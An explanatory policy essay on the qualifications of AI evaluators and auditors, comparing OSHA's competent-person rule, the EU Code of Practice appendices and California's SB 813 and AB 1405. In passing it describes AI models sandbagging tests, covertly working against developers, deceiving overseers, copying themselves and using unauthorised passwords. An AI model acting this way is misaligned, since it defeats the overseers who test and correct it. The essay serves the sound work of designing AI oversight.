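# Who is qualified to audit and red-team AI systems: subject expertise and expertise in the hazard

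## What does it mean to require a qualified AI evaluator?

AI developers test their own systems before release, and increasingly they also let external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the company, test them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a system can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or carrying out tasks that nobody assigned, and others examine the company's safety procedures.

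The terms "evaluation", "audit" and "red-teaming" overlap in everyday use. Evaluation is the broadest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An audit is a systematic, independent check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. An audit can include red-teaming, but red-teaming is not itself an audit unless someone has set the criteria for passing in advance.

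Brundage and colleagues specify in their definition of an audit that "a qualified party" does the examining. Few would object to that, but it is hard to settle who counts as qualified. Rule-makers have begun trying to do so, including in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and in California's SB 813, a law on AI auditors.

The people now doing this work come from several trades. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* named three that it works with: METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology; and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR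 again, with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Those jobs call for expertise in machine learning rather than chemistry, whereas SecureBio's work plainly needs biologists. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues would let law firms, accounting firms and penetration testers (specialists in breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission) provide audits as well.

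### Hazards, risks and two kinds of expertise

A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk also includes how likely and how severe the harm is. If a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, that ability is a hazard. The risk depends on factors such as who is likely to ask, whether they could carry out the steps in a laboratory, and how far the virus would spread. Someone who can identify the hazard may not know how to estimate the risk.

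Domain-specific expertise is knowledge of an established field or profession that a rule names in advance, such as medicine, law or accountancy. Hazard-relevant expertise is the knowledge, from any field, that an evaluator needs to find and judge the hazard under test. The two largely overlap for a dangerous laboratory protocol, because most of what the evaluator has to know is biology. They differ when the hazard is an AI agent (a system that acts through software on its own) exceeding the permissions its user gave it. No established profession covers that hazard, and the people who know most about it have learned by testing agents.

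### Competent and qualified persons on a building site

US workplace-safety law has distinguished between a similar pair of ideas for decades. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines both in its construction rules, at section 1926.32 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A "competent person" is someone "capable of identifying existing and predictable hazards in the surroundings or working conditions" who also has "authorization to take prompt corrective measures to eliminate them" (OSHA, 2020). A "qualified" person is someone who "has successfully demonstrated his ability to solve or resolve problems" in the subject or project at hand, either through "a recognized degree, certificate, or professional standing" or through "extensive knowledge, training, and experience". FindLaw's copy of the rule had the same wording in January 2025.

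The second definition is looser than a pure credential rule, since long experience can substitute for the degree. The two definitions differ more in what each person has to be good at. Responding to a consultant's question about competent persons, OSHA (1992) wrote that a qualified engineer "might have more technical expertise" and still lack "expertise in hazard recognition", or the authority to correct a hazard. For example, an engineer may be able to calculate the load on a trench wall but not notice when one is about to collapse.

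The same letter explains that competence under the hazard test depends on the context. For excavations, OSHA wanted specific training in soils analysis and protective systems, and knowledge of the excavation standard itself. OSHA started from the hazard, collapsing trenches, and so narrowed an open-ended test to a short list of subjects. In places it also combines the two tests. OSHA's *Trenches and Excavations » Competent Person* requires a ramp that carries equipment into an excavation to be designed by "a competent person qualified in structural design".

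Two parts of this arrangement carry over badly to AI. The first is the competent person's authority, for example to order workers out of a trench that shows signs of caving in. External AI evaluators mostly lack such power. They report their findings, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

The other question is who decides that an evaluator is qualified. When a man asked how the Department of Labor could recognise him as a competent or accredited person, OSHA (1977) answered that the employer assigns or approves the competent person. The agency's current guidance, *Competent Person*, still bases competence on "training and/or experience". This is tolerable on a building site, because soil mechanics is a settled subject and an inspector can check the employer's choice against it. An AI developer that appointed its own competent person would be choosing its own examiner, and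 AI evaluation is a far less settled subject. Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

### Three candidates for one test

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen, and three people offer to test it.

A virologist with twenty years of laboratory experience can tell a protocol that would work from one that merely sounds right, and she knows which steps beginners fail at. But if she has never tested an AI model and the chatbot refuses to answer her questions, she may conclude that it is safe, when a different phrasing would have got an answer.

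The model tester has the opposite problem. He is skilled at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that a weak result reflects the model and not the tester. He knows how to get past refusals, and he watches for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. But he cannot grade the model's answers, because fluent nonsense about viral culture looks to him much like real instructions.

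The systems auditor holds a recognised certificate in auditing computer systems. She can establish whether the company ran the safety tests it claims, whether the records are complete, and whether anyone overrode the procedure for approving a release, but she cannot elicit the dangerous answer or recognise it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of subject experts who tried their own biology scenarios end to end on the models behind ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model would help both an expert like themselves and a novice, and marked where it gave usable help with a step and where it only summarised. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. The company also gave the panel a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones, so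 the experts did not need a model tester's skill at getting round refusals. Getting past refusals is only part of elicitation, though, and a virologist using such a model could still ask her questions badly.

Brundage and colleagues give an example of a conclusion from a moderately thorough audit: the auditors reproduced the company's tests of the model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. The auditor's contribution is closer to this. She could sign the part about the procedure, but she would need the model tester for the part about reproducing the tests.

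### Five ways to write the rule

A rule-maker who wants good evaluators can require nothing, name a profession or credential, list acceptable fields, require expertise relevant to the hazard, or make evaluators disclose their qualifications and let others judge. The table shows how the three candidates fare under each option. It uses an invented credential and list of fields, and different choices would change the results.

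| Form of rule | Virologist | Model tester | Systems auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Named credential (a systems-audit certificate) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| List of fields (biology, AI evaluation or cybersecurity; any one is enough) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Relevance to the hazard | Passes only with help on elicitation | Passes only with help on biology | Fails, unless the hazard includes weak company controls |
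| Disclosure | May test; must state that she is new to AI | May test; must state that he is new to biology | May test; must state that she is new to both |

One option is to set no requirement for evaluators' qualifications. This leaves nothing to check and avoids excluding capable people who lack a diploma, which matters in a field this young. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. The quoted wording calls for independence but does not specify what the evaluator must know. The danger is that a report saying "We found no evidence that the chatbot can help make a pathogen" reads the same whether the evaluator looked hard or did not know how to look. The problem is worse when a company benefits from passing. Brundage and colleagues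 warn that granting a broad shield from legal liability in return for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors" would leave almost everybody worse off.

**A named profession or credential.** Certification attests that a person or system meets a standard, and accreditation attests that an organisation is competent to audit or certify. A clerk can confirm either in a few minutes, but can't tell whether the certificate is relevant to the hazard. The systems auditor therefore qualifies, although she is the least able to help with a question about viruses. Had the rule named a doctorate in virology, only the virologist would have qualified. The model tester fails under either rule because his field has had little time to produce credentials. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme. Their programme would have a foundation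 tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, which would make the credential much more relevant to the hazard. They would also let people without accreditation take part in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

A rule can require expertise from **a list of fields**. A CV is usually enough to check someone against the list, which can include skills that no certificate covers yet. The list can also get long. Guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The rule's effect depends heavily on whether a candidate needs expertise in one field or several.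 If a candidate needs biology *or* AI evaluation, the virologist may test the chatbot alone, get repeated refusals and report no problems. If a candidate needs both, none of the three candidates qualifies, and the developer has to hire a team.

A list of qualifying fields can also be too broad, since "biology" would admit an ornithologist. Lists also go out of date. Someone writing one before AI agents existed would have had no reason to include people who test them. A very short list can leave out much of the expertise the job requires. Anthropic writes that evaluators need expertise in assessing the capabilities of frontier models, including how evaluations go wrong. Taken alone, that requirement would admit a model tester and exclude a virologist, though the company's work with SecureBio suggests it also wants biological knowledge.

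The competent-person approach defines qualification by relevance to the hazard, and it fits the pathogen case best. Under this approach, someone must ask what a tester would need to know to catch the particular danger. Here, the tester needs to know both how to get the dangerous material out of the model and how to recognise it. The virologist nearly qualifies alone if the developer gives her a model that never refuses, so whether she qualifies depends partly on the access she gets.

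But the rule is hard to check. To confirm that an evaluator's knowledge is relevant, an official must understand the hazard well enough to say what is relevant to it, and officials who understood it that well would have less need of the evaluator. "Relevant" can also be read broadly. The systems auditor could argue, with some justification, that her knowledge of company controls is relevant because a dangerous model reaches the public through a failure of those controls. And the test works only for hazards that somebody has already identified. A team chosen to examine virology, for example, may not notice that the model has started using passwords nobody gave it.

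**Disclosure.** The evaluator publishes what she knows and does not know, and customers, regulators or other evaluators decide how much weight to give her findings. It is easy to check that she has published a statement. Several evaluation organisations already disclose their working conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers the circumstances of a test and conflicts of interest. NPR found that in one such statement, SecureBio reported having four business days to examine an OpenAI model, although the standard says 20 or more are often necessary. Any reader can see that so little time makes the result less reliable, but qualifications are harder to interpret. "No prior experience of model evaluation" will alarm a specialist but may mean nothing to a hospital deciding whether to buy the chatbot.

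Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work. For most hazards, those results would be a better guide to an evaluator's skill than a CV. Sharing them is a problem with pathogens, because the best evidence of a virologist's skill would be the dangerous answers she obtained and her notes on which of them would work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to withhold sensitive details where sharing them could enable misuse, so most outside readers would still have to rely on the CV.

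## What expertise do the European rules ask for?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to models of that kind. The evaluation must be state of the art and include adversarial testing, but the article doesn't specify who should do it. That is covered in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse may show this some other way.

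The rules on evaluators are in two appendices to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about systemic risk. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Separate rules cover notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI products, and the auditors of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

### "Domain knowledge of the systemic risk"

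Appendix 3.4 applies to any team that conducts these evaluations, whether or not its members work for the developer. The team must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". Three "indicative qualifications" follow:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the systemic risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the systemic risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
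- three years' work in a field directly relevant to the systemic risk or, if the field is nascent, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. An external evaluator must have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". Evaluators also need information security protocols, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. These last two conditions are unrelated to understanding the hazard, and probably count against a professor working alone, who may know a great deal about viruses but is unlikely to run a secure computer network.

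The Code uses the word "domain", but it requires expertise relevant to the hazard. Neither appendix lists acceptable fields or mentions biology, computer science or law. Each qualification depends on the risk: the doctorate has to be relevant to it, the evaluation method has to be for it, and the three years of experience have to be in a field directly relevant to it. An ornithologist would satisfy a rule that asked for "biology", but she would not qualify here unless her work was relevant to the risk, as a thesis on avian influenza might be.

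A summary of the requirement can easily omit domain knowledge. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers' practice with these appendices, summarises the expertise requirement as "relevant technical expertise (academic or professional)". The model tester from the pathogen example could meet that description without knowing about pathogens, but Appendix 3.5 requires that knowledge too.

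The glossary defines "appropriate", "including" and "state of the art" but not "indicative". The word's ordinary meaning suggests that the three qualifications are signs of expertise and that none is compulsory. A developer could put a self-taught hacker with no degree, no publications and two years' experience on its cyber team and argue that her record proves her ability. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could also find a team full of doctorates inadequate. Appendix 3.5 is firmer, stating what adequate qualification "requires", but it gives no examples of "significant" expertise.

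The three qualifications are evidence of "technical expertise and/or relevant domain knowledge", but the Code also doesn't specify which of the two each qualification proves. Three virologists with doctorates would each satisfy the list, even if none of them had ever tested a model. The word "combine" ought to rule this team out, particularly as the Code's recitals call for purposive interpretation, which means reading each rule in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But a developer that wanted a cheap team could cite the wording of the list in its defence. The second qualification is the best single evidence of both kinds of expertise, because a person who has designed a widely used test of whether models can help with virology has probably had to learn about models and about viruses.

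### Does the test apply to the team, the firm or the person?

Appendix 3.4 puts the duty on teams, although the qualifications it lists are those of individuals. A team can therefore pass with a virologist who knows nothing about language models, as long as another member understands them. The appendix sets no minimum for each member and no ratio between the two kinds of expert. One biologist among twenty engineers would seem to be enough on paper, even if the engineers never consulted her.

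Under Appendix 3.5 the test applies to the evaluator, and the glossary allows an "independent external" party to be a natural or legal person (an individual or an organisation). Oddly, the virologist and the model tester in the pathogen example would both fail as freelancers, because each lacks half of what the Code requires, but a company they registered together would pass. If the Code is read according to its purpose, the developer could presumably hire them as a pair, but the literal text favours firms over individuals. The systems auditor fails on either reading, since the job is to evaluate the model.

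A large firm could also pass by employing biologists who never work on the evaluation in question. Appendix 3.5 guards against this by requiring external evaluations to follow the rest of Appendix 3, so the people doing the testing must also combine the two kinds of knowledge. But Appendix 3.4 weakens this safeguard by letting developers rely on the evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate.

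The developer makes the initial choice, as the employer does on an American building site, so it is the first to decide whether a biologist's experience is "significant". But unlike OSHA's rule, the Code requires the evaluator to be financially and operationally independent.

### Four risks and the knowledge each one needs

Appendix 1.4 of the Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The expertise wording is the same for all four, but its effect is very different for each.

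The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one risk, but it spans at least four academic subjects. A nuclear engineer has little to contribute on growing viruses, and neither appendix specifies whether expertise in one part counts as expertise for the whole. The Code's description also ranges from designing a weapon, through acquiring materials, to releasing it, so laboratory skill is only part of the expertise needed. Evaluators have to judge whether a model significantly lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so they need to know what those barriers are and where beginners get stuck.

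Even choosing what to test takes knowledge of the hazard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers based mainly on the Code's third draft, defines an unacceptable level of chemical and biological risk partly by whether a weapon could kill more than 100 people. It leaves radiological weapons out of that definition because even a successful attack would be expected to kill few people. That may well be right, but a machine-learning engineer isn't qualified to judge it.

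Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives its overseers or copies itself. The relevant domain is AI itself, especially the study of how models come to pursue goals that nobody gave them, and most people who know this domain also have the technical skill the Code asks for. A model tester can therefore qualify without help from another profession. METR's template, for example, includes a threshold at which a model roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, and only someone who knows AI research firsthand could judge whether a model had reached it.

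The allowance for nascent fields fits this risk best. Few people could have spent three years on it when the Code appeared, so the drafters let study or transferable work count instead. This is sensible, but it relaxes the standard for the hazard where a regulator will find expertise hardest to check. An official can ask a virologist's colleagues whether she is competent, but a specialist in deceptive models has few such colleagues, and several of them work for the developers.

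**Cyber offence**, by contrast, has an established profession to recruit from. Penetration testers can qualify without a doctorate, through either the three-year route or the "equivalent research or engineering experience" in the first qualification. But METR's example of an unacceptable cyber risk is a model that can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations, at no more than the cost of human experts. Someone who tests the websites of regional banks may never have seen an operation of that kind. Attacks on critical infrastructure are another specialism, because a power grid runs on different systems from an office. METR adds that scores on public hacking benchmarks do not translate clearly into real-world harm, so an evaluation would still need someone who can interpret them.

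It is hard to say who is an expert in harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or important decision-makers. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European technology-policy think tank, mentions social scientists and disinformation experts among those needed for evaluation. A psychologist who runs persuasion experiments could qualify, as could a political scientist or an investigator who has traced influence campaigns, but they would test different things and might disagree about the result. METR's template leaves the justification and scenarios for this risk blank and includes a note that the definition of the unacceptable level is vague. Without a clearer definition of the hazard, a requirement for relevant expertise can exclude very few people.

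### Matching the people who would misuse the model

Besides credentials, the Code sets a standard for technique. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Examples include giving the model more computing time, attaching tools, rewriting prompts and fine-tuning (training the model further on selected material). At a minimum, the evaluation must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the scenario under test and reproduce the conditions in which people are expected to use the model.

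The skill a tester needs thus depends on the attacker in the scenario. Matching a lone beginner who is trying to grow a pathogen takes little skill, although the state-of-the-art requirement still applies. Matching a cyber attacker can take a great deal. The Code's glossary describes a serious non-state attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and an existing infrastructure for attacks. The drafters wrote that definition for protecting models from theft, but it suggests whom a cyber evaluator might have to match.

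Ten people working for three months put in thirty person-months. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and a team of three would put in about three person-months in that time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the evaluators, because the Code entitles them, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, while criminals have to spend time getting past refusals. The rule is also about ability, and a skilled team can show in a week that an attack is possible without carrying it out. But a team in which nobody has ever planned such an attack would struggle to know what to try. External evaluators also don't always get 20 days. SecureBio, for example, had four days with an OpenAI model.

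Knowing the opponent is arguably a separate kind of expertise. A virologist understands viruses but may have no idea how a terrorist group divides up its work or which instructions its members would fail to follow. Police and intelligence officers know more about that. The Code does not specify a field, so they could count as having "domain knowledge of the systemic risk", but a developer reading the list of qualifications would be unlikely to think of them first.

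For loss of control, the relevant part of Appendix 3.2 is the duty to minimise deception by the model, such as sandbagging, because there may be no misuser whose skills the tester has to match. The tester has to notice when the model is being deceptive, and models' abilities change with each release. A PhD from 2019 is therefore poor evidence of that skill. Using a well-known evaluation method is also poor evidence if today's models have learned to recognise it.

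Outsiders can check some of this from published reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of the same eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It notes, for example, flexible limits on the amount of text a model could generate in cyber tests, and CBRN results based on five attempts at each problem. Such details show whether the testers gave the model a fair chance, but much less about whether they asked it the right questions.

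### How the wording changed between drafts

The Code went through three drafts in the five months from November 2024. The expertise rules became longer and more specific before the drafters loosened them. The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the third draft as METR paraphrased it in its template, and the final text.

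| Version | Who may evaluate | Standard of elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Evaluators "qualified for the relevant risk" | Best in class, so as to bring out a model's full capabilities |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Teams with competence in machine learning and "access to the relevant domain expertise" | State of the art, matching the realistic abilities of potential misusers |
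| Third draft, March 2025 (METR's paraphrase) | Multidisciplinary teams that include members with at least one of three qualifications | State of the art, matching the realistic abilities of potential misusers |
| Final text, July 2025 | Teams that combine technical expertise with domain knowledge of the risk; the three qualifications are "indicative" | At least state of the art, and at least matching the misusers in the scenario |

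The first draft already made expertise in the hazard the criterion for evaluators. Its open questions included "What constitutes an appropriate third-party evaluator?" and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". The question about evaluators fell within the remit of the working group on governance, whose vice-chairs included Anka Reuel of Stanford.

The second draft, a month later, required evaluation teams to have "competence in machine learning" but only to have access to subject-matter expertise. A team of engineers who could consult a virologist could have complied. The draft also defined a state-of-the-art evaluation method as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best, which gave biologists no say in whether a biology test was good. For the highest risks, it required the engineering hours spent on elicitation to reach 75% of those spent on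 elicitation in the developer's largest internal project outside safety.

The drafters removed all such performance indicators from the next version, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). METR reports that this draft also set the firmest qualifications: PhDs, publications or equivalent contributions showing expertise in model evaluation; experience of building a recognised evaluation; or at least three years in a directly relevant field. METR's paraphrase ties the PhD to expertise in model evaluation, while the final text ties it to the systemic risk. If METR's paraphrase is accurate, the last round of drafting shifted the academic qualification towards expertise in the hazard, making a PhD in virology clearly useful when its value had previously been doubtful.

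Microsoft objected to the list. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it called for removing "prescriptive requirements" for the qualifications of internal teams, and wanted such qualifications to stay optional until verifiable standards exist. It argued that a criterion such as a PhD favours one type of assessor without evidence that this type does better work. It also pointed out that in a large organisation one group may devise an evaluation and another run it. For similar reasons, it asked the drafters to "adjust the framing" of any qualifications for external evaluators. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying.

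The final text gives Microsoft about half of what it wanted on this point. It keeps the PhD, but only as an indication, and does not repeat the list in the requirements for external evaluators. It is unclear whether Microsoft's lobbying caused the change, because about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and others may have made the same request.

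Microsoft was less successful in asking for external assessment to be optional, and encouraged only where a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked in-house expertise and qualified assessors were available. The final Code makes external assessment the default. Interface had argued for a mandate, partly because small developers can't hire every kind of specialist and would gain from a larger market of outside ones. Microsoft also asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the main list of risks, but they kept it on.

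Its argument against requiring a PhD is good but incomplete. Nobody had shown that people with doctorates make better evaluators, and the requirement would have seemed somewhat absurd in cyber offence. But officials can enforce a firm list of qualifications, and removing that list benefits a company whose evaluators are under scrutiny.

### Experts who work for the Commission

Developers choose the evaluators under the Code, but the Commission can also test models itself, and the Act sets its own criteria for the experts who do that testing. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel that Article 68 creates to support enforcement. Panel members can also alert the AI Office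 to a dangerous model.

The experts must meet the conditions in Article 68 whether or not they sit on the panel. They need scientific or technical expertise "in the field of AI", independence from AI providers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission set the panel's rules in an implementing regulation in March 2025 and invited applications for 60 places that summer.

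This rule is of the other kind because it names a field in advance. Taken literally, it reverses the outcome of the pathogen example. The model tester may evaluate a chatbot's knowledge of viruses for the Commission, but the virologist may not, because AI isn't her field. A virologist who had spent a year or two testing models could reasonably claim expertise in both. Such people exist, but requiring everyone on a team to know AI shrinks the pool of candidates considerably. It is stricter than the Code, which lets a team divide the knowledge among its members. Article 92 also directs the Commission to adopt implementing acts on how it selects and involves these experts, and the Commission could use them to require knowledge of the hazard.

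The AI Office has taken a different approach when buying help, dividing the work by risk. Its 2025 call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million, had six lots. Four matched the Code's specified risks, a fifth covered sociotechnical risks, and the last was for software to test AI agents. Bidders for the CBRN lot needed CBRN expertise, and a firm that studied manipulation could bid for the manipulation lot alone. This division brings in much of the subject knowledge that Article 68 omits. It is less clear whether a contractor's biologists could take part in a formal evaluation under Article 92 without meeting the requirement for AI expertise themselves.

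Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Its officials would need to understand the hazard themselves to use these powers against a developer whose evaluators were underqualified. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter worried about this in a statement accompanying the Commission's final text. They praised the AI Office's technical staff but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they urged the Commission to change its recruitment rules. Their model was Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but approaches candidates directly, sometimes by flying to California, and pays them far more than governments normally do.

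## What expertise do rules in North America ask for?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, makes auditors register. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no other American state had regulated who may conduct AI audits.

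California has described AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, as SB 813 states explicitly, whereas the EU describes testers and also requires developers to have their models tested. A developer in California might still want an audit for its reputation or in case it is sued. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

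### "Sufficient technical expertise"

The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The auditor must also have expertise in identifying the metrics and methods used in such an assessment. The law doesn't mention biology, computer security, accountancy or any other field. Applicants send the agency their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency writes the selection criteria and must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess risks, has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

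This is a looser test of hazard-relevant expertise than the EU Code's. It refers to an AI system's risks in general, not the particular risk being tested, and the agency designates the organisation as a whole. A company with forty penetration testers and no biologists could fairly claim expertise in assessing risks. Once the agency had designated it, the statute would not stop it from assessing whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus. The agency could prevent this by designating organisations for particular hazards, since the statute lets it add criteria.

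It is also unclear what the expertise has to be sufficient for. In July 2026 an Assembly committee proposed the wording "sufficient technical expertise to conduct covered audits", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), but the enacted version ends at "expertise". The meaning of "technical" is unclear too. Growing viruses is technical work in the ordinary sense, but people in AI policy often use the word for software and machine learning, and the EU Code contrasts technical expertise with domain knowledge. If the agency adopted the narrower meaning, it could designate a team of engineers who had never worked with a subject expert.

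An IVO may employ its experts or "otherwise" engage them. The model tester from the pathogen example could therefore set up an organisation and hire the virologist for the few weeks he needed her. That is a sensible way to cover a rare subject, but the agency may not know who will do the work when it designates the organisation. Designated IVOs must report only once a year on their methods and on any changes to the information in their applications, so the agency might not learn for months that an IVO's only biologist had left.

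The people advising on the criteria will come largely from the AI field. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It can also consult universities, consumer groups and others, but the law doesn't require it to include anyone with expertise in the subjects where AI might do harm. At an event for United Nations officials in September 2026, McNerney promised that companies would be "evaluated by folks that understand the process, that understand the technology", Jefferson Public Radio reported. That description fits systems auditors and model testers better than virologists.

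### How SB 813 lost its list of dangers

SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private regulators. Under the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against most claims for injury or property damage. In choosing the organisations, the Attorney General would have considered their staff's qualifications and the quality of their plans. Each plan had to cover cybersecurity, CBRN threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape from the developer's systems, which are close to the four systemic risks in the EU Code. The bill didn't require an expert on each risk, but the Attorney General could have used the list to assess an applicant's staff.

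In its analysis, the Senate committee criticised the bill because essentially any entity could apply, and because an organisation whose plan covered one segment of the AI market could then certify models in another. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. Several groups doubted that the Attorney General's office understood the technology well enough to judge a plan, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted a state body with technical expertise to make the choice.

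According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026), the Senate passed a different scheme on 27 January 2026 that included a state commission on AI standards as well as IVOs. By July the bill gave the commission seven members, including an academic with experience of AI safety research, an accountant and the Attorney General. The commission would publish minimum standards and stricter "advanced" standards, and IVOs would assess systems against the advanced ones. This version listed abilities an IVO had to have, such as identifying foreseeable misuse and verifying that a system's level of risk suited the people it would affect.

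The Chamber of Commerce objected again, this time over subject knowledge. It wrote that AI is in use in health care, finance, transport and many other sectors, and that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to oversee standards for all of them. In its analysis, the Assembly committee took this objection seriously and suggested that working groups could draft the individual standards.

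By the end of August legislators had dropped the commission, the two tiers of standards and the list of capabilities, but kept the working groups. The wording on what an evaluator must understand had become less specific at each stage, from named dangers to general capabilities to "assessing the risks". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that technical requirements written into law risk going out of date before they take effect. If so, the agency will make the important decisions about expertise in its criteria, which it has yet to publish.

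### Registering as an auditor

From 1 January 2029 nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" in California without being on the state's register. Registration involves no test of knowledge, and an auditor without certifications can still register. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to supply its contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency will publish this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

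Once an auditor takes on a job, however, the law requires the people assigned to it to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" to do it competently, including "any specialized expertise necessary for the subject matter and scope of the audit". This is much closer to the EU Code's rule for teams than anything in SB 813. The company with forty penetration testers could register, but it could not lawfully staff an audit that depended on biology with those testers alone.

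The auditor decides what expertise is necessary. If it decides badly, the agency investigates only after someone notices and complains, and must give the auditor a chance to correct the problem before removing it from the register. A client that has just received a favourable report is unlikely to complain. The auditor's own staff may be a better source of complaints, since AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing employees who report misconduct, and a junior team member would know if the team had no biologist. The audit report must describe matters the team didn't assess and gaps in its evidence or access, but it doesn't have to mention gaps in the team's knowledge.

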